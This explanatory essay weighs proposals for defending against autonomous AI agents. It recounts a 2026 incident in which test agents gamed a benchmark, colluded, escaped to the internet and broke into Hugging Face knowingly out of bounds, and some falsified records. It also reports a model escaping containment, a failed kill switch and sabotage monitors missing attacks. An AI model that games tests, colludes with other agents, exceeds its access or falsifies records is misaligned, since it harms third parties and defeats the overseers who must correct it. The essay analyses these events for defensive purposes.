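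In *A Safety Case for the Scientist AI*, a set of slides from October 2025, Bengio calls for global governance as well as technical protection, because a few misguided, greedy or competitive people would be enough to cause trouble. His *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* sets out what that governance might look like. Regulators would apply broad principles instead of rigid rules, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for American aircraft. Companies would have independent scientists and members of the public on their boards. They would also need much better security, because someone who steals a finished model can adapt it cheaply.

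Bengio suggests treaties to deal with agents built abroad. A treaty needs a common interest and a way to check that everyone is complying. Governments should share an interest in avoiding extinction, if they understand the danger. Checking compliance is harder because software is easy to change and hide, so Bengio suggests using controls built into advanced chips. He adds that poorer countries would have little reason to sign unless the treaty gave them a share of AI's benefits.

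He also wants research on countermeasures, but doubts people would find them all in time, especially against biological weapons. Human armies have mostly avoided such weapons because a pathogen could infect their own side. That risk wouldn't deter an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* goes further, saying that regulations and treaties can reduce the danger but not remove it, and that a safe agentic superintelligence "may be necessary to defend humanity against a rogue system". This is a significant concession from people who want to build non-agentic AI. Before anyone built such an agent, they would use Scientist AI to find out whether it could be made safe, because an untrusted agent might sabotage the research. Until that work succeeds, people would have only guardrails, laws and whatever countermeasures exist.

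### Aguirre's limits on computing power

Aguirre wants to keep bounded tools and cap the computing power that anyone may use to train or run AI. The cap is meant to rule out systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable all at once. Tools would then have to defend only against weaker agents, which is a much more reasonable expectation.

He prefers prevention because of the dangers he sees in the current path. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* warns that advanced AI could make terrorists and rogue states much more dangerous without giving anyone a matching ability to stop them. It also predicts that competition will lead to the gradual delegation that Uuk and colleagues call passive loss of control, until a chief executive's job amounts to clicking "yes, go ahead".

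The chapter describes four ways a race between companies or countries could end: an agreement or outside force stops it, one side wins and stops everyone else, the competitors destroy each other's ability to continue, or several of them reach superintelligence at about the same time. Aguirre expects the last three to lead to war or loss of control, so stopping the race is the only option left.

That is also the hardest part of his proposal. According to the chapter, no competitor wants to stop alone, and a peaceful halt between countries would take unprecedented coordination. If only some countries observed the cap, they would have nothing but tools to defend against the others' agents, which is the situation the cap was supposed to prevent.

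A cap could also become less effective over time. Bengio, who favors controls on chips, acknowledges that they could fail if researchers found ways to train powerful AI with far less computation. Suppose training a dangerous system today takes 1,000 times the permitted computation, and the requirement halves every year. The system would fit under the cap in about ten years, or in five if the requirement halved every six months. Governments could lower the cap, but each reduction would restrict more useful work and require checks on more machines. A cap that covers only training also wouldn't stop people from running capable models that thieves have already copied.

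A cap that lasted ten years could still be very valuable, because it would give defenders much longer to repair old software and give researchers time to develop safer designs. But its value would depend on how well they used that time.

### LeCun's police

According to Fortune, LeCun does not think today's AI systems pose catastrophic risks to humanity. He has argued that better AI will deal with future systems that behave badly, much as police deal with criminals. Unlike the other replies, this one leaves open whether the defenders will be tools.

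How much agency AI police would need depends on what they do. Human police don't ask a judge before stopping a robbery they can see, but they usually need a warrant to search a house. Software could work the same way. A pre-authorized response can disconnect an infected laptop, as an officer would stop the robbery. Searching a hospital's network for an intruder takes a task-limited agent, with the hospital's consent in place of a warrant.

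Pursuing a hostile agent is harder to do within firm limits. If the agent copies itself from a rented server in one country to hacked machines in three others, the police have to find it, get access to those machines and adapt when it moves again. They could do this as a series of bounded tasks, each authorized separately, but if the agent moves every few minutes and a court takes a day to authorize each task, the police would always be behind. To keep up, they would need standing permission to enter other people's computers and to choose which ones themselves. Software with that permission and no fixed end date would not be a bounded tool on most definitions.

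The objection doesn't show that AI police must be fully autonomous. Governments could agree on a short list of permitted actions, such as freezing a program for an hour while a judge considers the evidence. Following Drexler's distinction, software could handle the chase while people decided whom to chase and how far. The police's performance would then depend on how quickly courts could work and how many countries took part.

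Bengio criticizes a related argument, that good AIs would defeat bad ones because more people are good than bad. He argues that an owner's good intentions don't guarantee that an AI will behave well. AIs that police other AIs might therefore become dangerous themselves, and the danger would grow with the powers they need to pursue bad AIs. He also argues that a majority doesn't help much against a devastating first strike. Human police have a similar weakness, since they solve many crimes only after somebody has been hurt.

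### What each reply assumes

| Reply | Who has to adopt it | Coordination | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler's services | Governments and the operators of essential systems | Enough to run surveillance and let rivals inspect defenses | Long enough to install defenses widely before very capable agents spread |
| Bengio's guardrail | Everyone who runs a capable agent | Laws and treaties that reach people who would refuse it | The predictor must be ready before the agents that it would check |
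| Aguirre's limits | Every country with access to enough advanced chips | Near-universal agreement, with inspections | Agreement must come before anyone trains the system it forbids |
| LeCun's police | Defenders with AI at least as good as the attackers' | Little at home, much more for pursuit abroad | Little, provided that people can survive the first attack |

A single country could begin Drexler's preparations without waiting for a treaty, and would benefit from better defenses even if nobody else followed. The other proposals could help those preparations succeed. A cap on computing power would lengthen defenders' head start, and guardrails would reduce the number of agents that escape by accident. If governments can't agree on a cap, defenders will have less time to prepare and will probably have to give their own software more freedom to act.

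## What happened when autonomous agents attacked real organizations?

In July 2026, several hundred of OpenAI's autonomous agents attacked Hugging Face, and some stayed in its systems for about two and a half days. Nobody had told them to attack. Hugging Face defended itself with bounded AI, so the incident is the closest yet to a real test of whether such tools are enough. The company recovered without serious damage, but it was lucky, because many of the agents had stopped running before anyone locked them out.

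### The intrusion

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see how much the models could do. It ran tens of thousands of agents in parallel, and each was supposed to work alone. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, some of which may have been impossible, and that agents given these 198 tended to look for ways to cheat. Some of them worked out how to message each other, and flaws in OpenAI's internal software let them reach the internet.

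The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were rogue, but no criminal or hostile state took part in the attack. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security expert Schneier (2026) asks how the case differs from the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped from the lab.

Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. They counted about 1,200 agents that used an improvised message board and about 700 that joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). A few coordinated the attack by dividing the work into "lanes" and assigning other agents to them. Over 90% of the agents active on the board during the attack took part, even though their reasoning showed they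 recognized it as out of bounds.

Hugging Face at first concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. The agents had already found a way to generate correct answers, but they expected a scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer they had reached by cheating. OpenAI had no such scorer, so the agents could have passed by submitting those answers, without breaking into a company.

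Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* traces about 17,600 recovered actions that the agents took from July 9 to July 13. On the first two days, the agents mostly set up a base outside Hugging Face and looked for a way in. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists Saturday, July 11, as the busiest day, with 7,677 actions, roughly one every 11 seconds. Early that morning, an agent found that a specially prepared dataset could make one of Hugging Face's servers return private files. At about 16:00 UTC, another agent got a worker, a server program that processes datasets, to run its commands. According to OpenAI, the agents went from controlling that one worker to having administrator access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together) in under 13 hours.

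Someone had made this much easier through an ordinary mistake, misconfiguring a shared credential so that it gave full control of several clusters. The agents obtained it on Saturday evening. A careful employee, or a task-limited agent told to look for accounts with too many rights, could have found the mistake first. But the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which draws on the views of hundreds of corporate security chiefs, warns that basic precautions alone can't stop autonomous agents. These agents had also found several previously unknown flaws, which no checklist would have included.

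The damage was fairly small. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed no customer content except five datasets connected with the test. The agents also downloaded four private code repositories and tried to change the company's source code, but no change reached its products. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that logs with no sign of bulk theft don't prove that no data was taken.

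### How Hugging Face responded

Hugging Face's monitoring produces a constant stream of security records, nearly all of them harmless. A language model sorts through them and looks for related signals. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits this system with flagging the intrusion. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, credits the Chinese model GLM-5.2 with the detection as well, but the disclosure mentions that model only in connection with the later analysis.

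According to ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), which summarizes Hugging Face's technical timeline, the AI that flagged the intrusion connected the signals but underestimated how serious they were, so it didn't alert the staff on call. But noze reports, from the same timeline, that the signals were never connected during the attack. ZenML's account fits Hugging Face's own disclosure better. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes, on any day of the week.

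The agents' methods made their attack hard to recognize. Rob Lee, a co-author of the Cloud Security Alliance's post-mortem, explains in an article for the training organization SANS that each early probe looked too minor to escalate. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face's explanation that thousands of failed attempts hid the successful one. Lee recommends planting fake credentials and servers. Employees have no reason to use them, so anyone who does is probably an intruder, and a simple rule can trigger an alert.

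Once people took charge, they found the component that had let the agents in and shut it down. They also cut off access to the internal network and replaced the stolen credentials. The agents had been operating from a customer's machine at Modal, a cloud company, so Hugging Face asked Modal to lock them out there too. Most of these steps were containment, but locking the agents out of the machine at Modal was interdiction and depended on Modal's cooperation.

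Investigators then used AI analysis agents to make sense of more than 17,000 recorded events. The agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials that the attackers had touched and separated real damage from false trails. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days and let it "match the adversary's speed". That fairly describes the investigation but not the whole response, because the attackers had already been inside for a weekend.

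A fast investigation was still useful, because defenders can't cancel a stolen password until they know it was stolen. The attackers had encoded much of what they took. noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators recovered once they had worked out the encoding with GLM-5.2's help.

The analysis left some findings uncertain because scattered pieces of the test's code looked just like the hidden programs intruders leave behind. According to SANS, Hugging Face therefore rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies instead of trying to prove that each machine was safe.

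All the AI Hugging Face describes was bounded. The model that sorted the alerts was advisory, because it made a judgment and left the action to people. Automatic paging is a pre-authorized response, although a very mild one. The analysis agents were task-limited. People gave them a log to explain, and the agents planned the work themselves. They produced findings and did not change live systems, so even someone who thinks tools should only give advice could probably accept them. Nothing in the disclosure suggests that Hugging Face used an open-ended agent, or that any AI disconnected machines on its own.

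It isn't clear that a more autonomous defender would have done better. If ZenML is right, the most damaging failure was a misjudged alert, and an autonomous defender could misjudge one too. A pre-authorized response might have helped more. For example, software could have isolated any dataset server that started requesting administrator credentials, much like the program that isolates an infected laptop. False alarms would sometimes have interrupted the service, but that is probably a small disruption compared with rebuilding a third of the infrastructure.

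### Models that refused to help

Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, which run on their providers' computers. ZenML identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face had to submit real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safety filters blocked these requests because they couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run on their own machines. Running the model itself also kept the credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

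The attackers had no such difficulty, because OpenAI had turned off the corresponding filters for its test. Forlini quotes David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, who wrote that the guardrails had "impaired defensive security" and that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones handle. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argued that defenders need open models, which are also the basis of his company's business. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that the administration was considering a ban on open-source models. Depending on its terms, such a ban could have deprived Hugging Face of the model it fell back on.

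Hugging Face was more cautious in its disclosure than its chief executive was, and said the episode is no argument against safety measures on hosted models. This seems right. The filters restricted which subjects a model would work on, which has little to do with whether a tool is bounded. GLM-5.2 ran without a commercial provider's filters, but it was still a bounded tool, analyzing a log on Hugging Face's computers because staff had asked it to. The episode shows that defenders need tools that can handle dangerous material, but not that those tools must be autonomous. One drawback of using GLM-5.2 is that criminals can download it too.

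Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before an attack. That is easier for a company that hosts AI models than for a hospital. The refusals probably delayed the investigation more than the containment, since Hugging Face recovered the attackers' logs from their outside base while it was already shutting them out.

### When the alarms went off

OpenAI and Hugging Face both had warnings, and in several cases the software noticed something well before people understood it.

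| Date in 2026 | Warning | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | OpenAI's monitoring detected agents scanning its research network | Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
| July 5 | OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after agents overloaded an internal service | Staff took the service offline, made repairs and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 11–13 | Hugging Face's AI linked signs of an intrusion, at an hour the company's disclosure does not give | Staff locked out the remaining agents on July 13 |
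| July 19 | OpenAI's monitoring detected unusual activity in its own systems | Staff investigated and connected the agents to Hugging Face on July 20 |

We can't tell how long Hugging Face's first alert went unanswered without knowing the hour it came. The company wrote on Thursday, July 16 that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests that staff learned of it on Monday. The agents first extracted private files at about 04:40 UTC on Saturday, and their last recorded action was a little under 58 hours later, at 14:14 on Monday.

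Nobody was behind the attack; OpenAI had started the test but didn't know about the attack. But Delangue told Forlini that Hugging Face had probably caught it before the people behind it got involved, and that this had made it easier to win.

OpenAI's June alert is at least as troubling as the missed one at Hugging Face. The monitoring worked, and the people who investigated found the right cause, but they decided the test could go on. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to a faster response. The safety of requiring human consent depends on the judgment of the people who give it, and these people probably thought of the agents as test subjects rather than intruders.

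### What ended the attack

The lockout on July 13 only partly explains why the attack subsided. Wijk and colleagues found that at about 01:30 UTC on Sunday, July 12, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same time, including the main coordinators of the attack. The agents hadn't been discussing any shared deadline, so the investigators think an outside process killed these runs. This was presumably not an attempt to stop the attack, because OpenAI hadn't discovered it yet. The times are reconstructions and could be slightly off, but Hugging Face's figures show a similar decline, from 7,677 actions on Saturday to 3,892 on Sunday and 1,130 on Monday.

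But the intrusion continued. More than a quarter of the recorded actions took place on Sunday and Monday, and on Monday agents were still using a stolen key to modify a private code repository. The lockout stopped that, and the remaining agents did little to get around it. One considered creating a new access token, found it couldn't, and decided to wait, while another mistook the lockout for an overloaded server.

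Agents intent on harm would have been much more dangerous. They could have encrypted or deleted files on Saturday night, when they already had administrator access and probably nobody at Hugging Face was responding. They could also have hidden a way back in. Even these agents might have done more damage if their coordinators had kept running, since the lockout was about 36 hours away. The case is good evidence that bounded tools can help people clean up after autonomous agents, but weak evidence that they can stop a determined attacker in time.

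OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any point if it had known what they were doing. It contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its own data. Three days later, while investigating the separate alarm, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. A week after the lockout, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack.

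The separate alarm also showed that an attack can outlast the agents that began it, whether or not those agents planned it. Agents running a different OpenAI model had found keys that the earlier ones left behind and used them to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal services. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and on July 25 it stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack.

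Hugging Face thus kept its losses tolerable and avoided a catastrophe, but it couldn't have met the strictest standard, which is that no hostile agent survives. Only OpenAI could have met it, because it owned the computers the agents ran on. A criminal running the agents on their own computers would have had no reason to cooperate.

### Other attacks

Hugging Face at least discovered its own intrusion. In other recent cases, somebody else noticed first.

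Anthropic reported in November 2025 that Chinese state-backed hackers had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to automate most of an espionage campaign. The campaign had about 30 targets, according to *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)*. Anthropic detected the misuse in mid-September by monitoring its own service, and it banned the accounts and notified victims. People chose the targets and made some of the important decisions, so the attack was less autonomous than the one on Hugging Face, but much more deliberate.

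The same page describes a campaign in which one person used two AI systems against nine Mexican government targets over about seven weeks. The company Gambit Security disclosed the campaign in February 2026 after recovering some of the attacker's materials.

Fast defensive software can lose its benefit when an attack is discovered late, because defenders can't respond until they know about it. If an agent altered a hospital's patient records and nobody noticed for three months, doctors might rely on false information the whole time.

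There may also have been an attack with a more destructive aim. Forlini reports that in July 2026 the security company Sysdig announced what it called the first completely autonomous ransomware attack, by an agent it named Jadepuffer. Sysdig then found a new version that targeted companies' trained AI models, which are expensive to replace and may have no backups.

People know about these few cases because somebody noticed them and chose to publish. More successful attacks may still be secret. The accounts also come mostly from those involved. Hugging Face described its own defense, OpenAI described its own agents, and security companies have a commercial interest in alarming discoveries.

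Wijk and colleagues are more independent and took no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI agreed on the questions with them and could remove non-public information from their report. They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack, to read most of the transcripts. Agents had faked records in at least 7% of the transcripts. The investigators found only small, obvious fakes, but they concede that they may have missed subtler ones and can't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol misled them.

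In the espionage campaign, Anthropic could notice the attack because the hackers were using its service. Criminals who run an open-weight model on their own machines have no supplier watching them. Their victims would have to discover the attack themselves, early enough to respond.

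## Can human-approved defense keep pace with an intrusion at machine speed?

People can usually approve each defensive step in time if the intruder needs most of a day to do serious harm, but often can't if it needs only half an hour. In many intrusions, the slowest part of the defense is noticing the attack, and faster approval doesn't shorten that. Once there is an alarm, software can save most of the remaining time by taking a few actions that people approved in advance. This works well only where acting on a false alarm does little damage.

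### How fast intruders and defenders are

Security companies often measure an intruder's speed by breakout time, the time between its first foothold and its first move to another system. Before breakout, defenders may only have to isolate one machine. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) found that criminals' average breakout time fell to 29 minutes in 2025, and that the fastest breakout took 27 seconds. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike says attackers are moving through networks in under 30 minutes* (2026) describes this as a 65% increase in speed, which implies an average of about 48 minutes the year before.

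Some criminals do their damage without breaking out of the system they first enter. CrowdStrike's August threat-hunting report (2026) describes a group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. Other criminals ran AI models on someone else's account and sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. Nobody could have read an alert and approved a response before most of those requests had gone through.

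Defenders are much slower to notice. Mandiant, a Google company, spent more than 500,000 hours investigating breaches in 2025. Its *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that intruders spent a median of 14 days inside before anyone detected them, up from 11 the year before. For espionage, the median was 122 days. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases and were told by someone else in the rest.

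Mandiant also measured how long criminals who break into a network take to hand it over to another group, such as a ransomware gang. The median fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's software during the break-in. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that hand-offs appeared in only 9% of the 2025 investigations. But a routine alert about one infected laptop can now mean that a ransomware gang already has access, and Kutscher advises security teams to treat such alerts as urgent.

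Most of these figures describe people using ordinary software. Kutscher doesn't consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 needed almost 13 hours to get from one server to administrator access across several clusters. That is a bigger step than a breakout, so the times aren't directly comparable, but it is still slower than "machine speed" suggests. Even if an agent sends each command in milliseconds, it can take hours to find one that works.

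Those hours may shrink. In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, Heather Adkins, Gadi Evron and Bruce Schneier suggest that agents could look for new weaknesses during an attack instead of months beforehand. Defenders are getting faster too. OpenAI says a high-speed mode of its coding agent has cut its engineers' incident investigations from hours to minutes, though it is describing its own product.

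### A race between two clocks

A simple model shows how much these times matter. Suppose an intruder needs *A* hours on average to reach something valuable, and defenders need *D* hours on average to notice and contain it. Suppose also that both times follow an exponential distribution, which means that each side is equally likely to finish in any given minute, however long it has already been trying. The intruder then finishes at a rate of 1/*A* per hour and the defenders at a rate of 1/*D*. The defenders' chance of finishing first is their share of the combined rate:

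P(defenders win) = (1/*D*) / (1/*A* + 1/*D*) = *A*/(*A* + *D*)

If the defenders always take exactly *D* hours while the intruder's time stays random, the defenders win with probability e^(−*D*/*A*). The table also includes this case.

| Intruder's average time | Defenders' average time | Defenders win, if their time varies | Defenders win, if their time is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 hours | 30 minutes | 96% | 96% |
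| 13 hours | 60 hours | 18% | 1% |
| 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 50% | 37% |
| 30 minutes | 1 minute | 97% | 97% |

The 13 hours come from the attack on Hugging Face, and 60 hours is roughly how long the agents stayed active there after they first extracted private files. A team that responded within half an hour would have had an excellent chance of winning, even with a person approving every step. Against an intruder about as fast as CrowdStrike's average criminal, the same team would win only half the time, while software that acts within a minute would nearly always win.

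The exponential assumption overstates slow defenders' chances of responding in time. It gives a team that averages 60 hours some chance of responding in ten minutes, even though a team that doesn't check its alerts until Monday cannot do so. This is why the second row falls from 18% to 1% when the response time is fixed.

The model also treats noticing and responding as one step. If they are separate steps that take exponentially distributed times with averages *D*₁ and *D*₂, the defenders' chance is *A*/(*A* + *D*₁) × *A*/(*A* + *D*₂). Suppose the intruder needs 30 minutes and the hospital takes ten hours on average to notice the intrusion. Replacing a 30-minute human response with a one-minute automatic one raises the hospital's chance from 2.4% to only 4.6%. If the hospital notices within three minutes on average, the same change raises its chance from 45% to 88%. Automatic responses therefore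 help most in organizations that already detect intrusions quickly.

A fast response doesn't help if the detector misses the attack. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports on Anthropic's tests of the software that monitored an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, for sabotage. Of 40 simulated attacks, the software missed half in all ten trials and caught only eight every time.

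Intruders can also try again. A hospital that wins 97% of its races has only about a 5% chance of winning 100 independent ones in a row. Every defeat counts the same in this formula, whether the hospital loses a list of email addresses or every patient record.

But defenders can gain time by slowing the intruder down. Suppose the intruder has to get through four separate barriers to reach the backups, and each takes 30 minutes on average. A team that also takes 30 minutes on average to respond would stop the intruder about 94% of the time, because the intruder would have to win four even bets in a row. Kutscher recommends something like this for backups, which ransomware gangs now try to destroy. Companies should keep them outside the main login system, so that an intruder who controls the rest of the network can't simply delete them. For a hospital that can't afford staff around the clock,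 adding barriers is probably a better investment than trying to approve responses faster.

### Resetting passwords on a schedule

Defenders can limit an intruder they haven't noticed. A hospital could replace every administrator password three times a day, whether or not anything looked wrong, so an intruder with a stolen password would have to steal a new one. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models this situation as a game in which two players compete for one resource, such as a password or a server. Either player can make a move to take control at any time, but each move has a cost, and neither learns who has control until making a move. A player's score is the fraction of time in control minus the average cost of the moves.

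*BG-FlipIn* (2025) restates the simplest version of the game, in which each player moves at regular intervals after a random start. Suppose the hospital resets its passwords every 8 hours and the intruder steals one every 24 hours. The theft happens at a random point between two resets, so the intruder has control for an average of 4 hours out of every 24, or one sixth of the time. In general, if the defender moves every *d* hours and the intruder every *a* hours, with *d* no greater than *a*, the intruder has control for *d*/(2*a*) of the time.

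This is a good result for a program that needs only a clock, but 4 hours a day is plenty for an intruder who can steal data in five minutes. Scheduled resets work better against slow harm, such as months of spying. They might also have interrupted the agents at Hugging Face during their 13-hour climb, though repeating the steps they had already worked out would probably have taken the agents much less time.

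An intruder who learns the schedule can steal the password right after a reset. With one theft a day, it then has control for 8 hours out of 24 instead of 4. If it can steal a new password after every reset, it has control almost all the time. Van Dijk and colleagues show that the defender can remove this advantage by drawing the gaps between resets from an exponential distribution, because knowing when the last reset happened then doesn't help the intruder predict the next one. With random resets every 8 hours on average, an intruder who steals a password every 8 hours has control about 63% of the time.

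However, if the intruder steals one password a day and doesn't know the schedule, random resets would raise its share from 17% to about 32%. This is because some of the random gaps between resets are very long, and a theft is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one. A hospital should therefore randomize only if it thinks an intruder can discover when the resets happen.

Frequent resets can also make an attack unprofitable. Suppose each theft costs the intruder the value of two hours of control. With resets every 8 hours, a theft gives it four hours of control on average, so it keeps attacking. With hourly resets, it gets only half an hour and would do better to give up. Van Dijk and colleagues conclude that moving fast is a good strategy if the defender's moves are cheap, and they see great potential in virtual machines, simulated computers that a company can easily discard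 and replace. AI may weaken this deterrent by making break-ins cheaper too, and an agent that ignores costs might never give up.

This assumes that a reset removes the intruder. Kutscher describes Brickstorm, a malicious program that spies install on network devices such as routers. It often survives cleanups and restarts, and some copies went undetected for nearly 400 days. From such a device, an intruder can read unprotected passwords as they cross the network, including new ones set in the reset.

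### Responses that people approve in advance

A pre-authorized response begins with an alarm instead of a clock, and the most useful ones take away something that an intruder needs.

If a hospital revokes a credential, every system that checks it will refuse the intruder, wherever the intruder is. This works well against a stolen password, but it may not end a session that is already open. Websites usually give a browser a token after someone logs in, so they don't have to ask for the password on every page. Kutscher reports that attackers collect these tokens, and an intruder with a copy may remain logged in after the password changes. The software therefore has to close the account's open sessions too.

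Isolating a machine, as in the earlier example of the infected laptop, stops malicious software on it from spreading, but doesn't stop an intruder who has already copied a password from the laptop and is using it elsewhere. A hospital that suspects an infection would probably need to isolate the laptop, revoke the credentials stored on it and end any sessions opened with them, all within about a minute, and none of these steps requires a program that makes plans.

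People can still review the decision afterwards. OpenAI takes this approach in a system that monitors its agents during long tasks. If an agent seems to be bypassing a restriction, the monitor can pause the session, which stops the agent from acting, and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

The same methods work on a company's own agents. Axios describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from the software company MuleSoft that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. It starts when an operator gives the order, so it carries out a human decision faster but doesn't remove the wait for one.

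### False alarms and deliberate triggers

Suppose a hospital's detector examines 10,000 events a day and wrongly triggers an isolation for 0.1% of them. That would be 10 false isolations a day, or about 300 a month. If the hospital has one real intrusion a month, only about one isolation in 300 would be justified.

Responding automatically could still be worthwhile. Suppose losing a race costs the hospital $1 million and an automatic response raises its chance of winning from 50% to 97%. The automatic response then saves about $470,000 a month on average, which exceeds the cost of the 300 mistakes if each costs less than about $1,600. If a false isolation takes away someone's laptop for half an hour and costs $50, the mistakes cost $15,000 in total, so the hospital should isolate laptops automatically. If each mistake disconnects the server with the medication records and costs $20,000, the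 total is $6 million, and the hospital should wait for a person's approval. These amounts are invented, but they show why the same detector can be good enough for one machine and not for another.

Normal activity is also becoming harder to tell apart from attacks. In CrowdStrike's August report, customers' own AI agents triggered 2.5 times as many leads for threat hunters as manual activity did. A hospital that adopts more agents may need to retrain its detectors or accept more false alarms.

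An attacker can trigger a defensive response on purpose. If a hospital locks any account after five wrong passwords, someone with a staff list can lock out every doctor without breaking into anything. An intruder could also imitate an infection on an important server so that the defense disconnects it. The hospital could let the software disconnect, say, 20 machines an hour before a person has to approve more, but an intruder who knows the limit could use it up on decoys.

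Using a language model as the detector creates another vulnerability, because attackers can hide instructions in the material it reads. *Why AI's current weaknesses help offense first*, an essay on AI in security, points out that a defensive agent with special privileges is a valuable target for manipulation, and argues that errors harm defenders more than attackers. An attacker can ask a model for twenty versions of a fraudulent message and throw away nineteen, but a defender who isolates the wrong machine has caused an outage. The essay recommends letting models suggest responses freely while strict rules govern what the software can carry out, how many systems it can affect and how quickly people can undo its actions.

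Security software can do widespread damage without an attacker. On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike automatically sent a faulty update to its customers, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. Airlines canceled flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in little more than an hour, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. The software had no goal of its own and very little freedom to act. It did so much harm because one mistake reached millions of machines almost at once and nobody could reverse it remotely.

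Companies can prevent most such accidents by trying a change on a few machines first. That is easy for a routine update but harder in an emergency, when a ten-minute delay might let the intruder spread. Isolating one laptop at a time avoids the problem, since a mistake affects only that laptop. A rule that disconnects an entire hospital needs much more testing beforehand, including tests of how to reconnect it.

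### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a procedure that the company adopted after the attack on Hugging Face. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough AI investigators. If these find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

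The important change is that OpenAI's rule pauses an agent when people are undecided. Under an ordinary approval rule, the agent continues until someone decides to stop it, so a busy or undecided team lets it run. OpenAI's rule might have made a difference in June, when its staff traced an alert about agents scanning the research network to a test and let the test continue. The scanning was real, so staff could hardly have called the alert false, but we don't know whether the new system would have treated it as critical.

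The 30 minutes for a decision come after an alert, which OpenAI aims to issue within 30 minutes after its monitoring picks up the activity. OpenAI has since built a central stop system, and its *Control Room* says a model's output ends at most 35 seconds after a decision. If the alert and the decision each take the full 30 minutes, the total delay is about 61 minutes. The formula for a fixed response time then gives a 92% chance of stopping an agent that needs 13 hours on average, but only a 13% chance for one that needs 30 minutes.

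*The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that OpenAI told 31 members of Congress in September that it was working toward fully autonomous shutdown for severe misalignment, which would remove the human delay. Removing the human decision would raise the defender's chance of winning the race against the 30-minute agent from 13% to 36% if the alert still took half an hour. To do much better, OpenAI would also have to speed up its automated investigators. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) lists four automated layers that come before the human response.

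These are worst-case figures, and many alerts will presumably arrive sooner. According to Axios, OpenAI says that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, which would have left people ample time to decide how to respond. But OpenAI designed the system after it knew how that attack had gone, so the claim is weak evidence of how the system would perform against an unfamiliar one.

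A shutdown also has to work. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on September 20 a research model escaped a restricted training environment through a gap in the filtering of internet address lookups, and that OpenAI's kill switch failed. If Control Room goes down, model output stops, which is the right default for research jobs because OpenAI can restart them later.

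OpenAI is unusually well placed to use such a rule because it owns the agents and the computers, and a mistaken pause mostly wastes computing time. It already accepts monitoring that adds roughly 20% to the computation being monitored. A hospital under attack can't pause someone else's agents. It can only disconnect its own systems, which may harm patients if the alarm is false.

### Which actions should wait for a person

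Automatic action makes most sense when delay would do serious harm, a mistake would do little, and people can undo the action quickly. Pausing a session, revoking a password and isolating a laptop usually meet these conditions. Wiping a server doesn't, because it may destroy the only copy of a file and the evidence of what the intruder did. Many urgent decisions can be split into an immediate step that software takes and a later one left to a person. For example, software can disconnect the server at once, which stops the intruder from using it, and let a person decide the next morning whether to wipe it.

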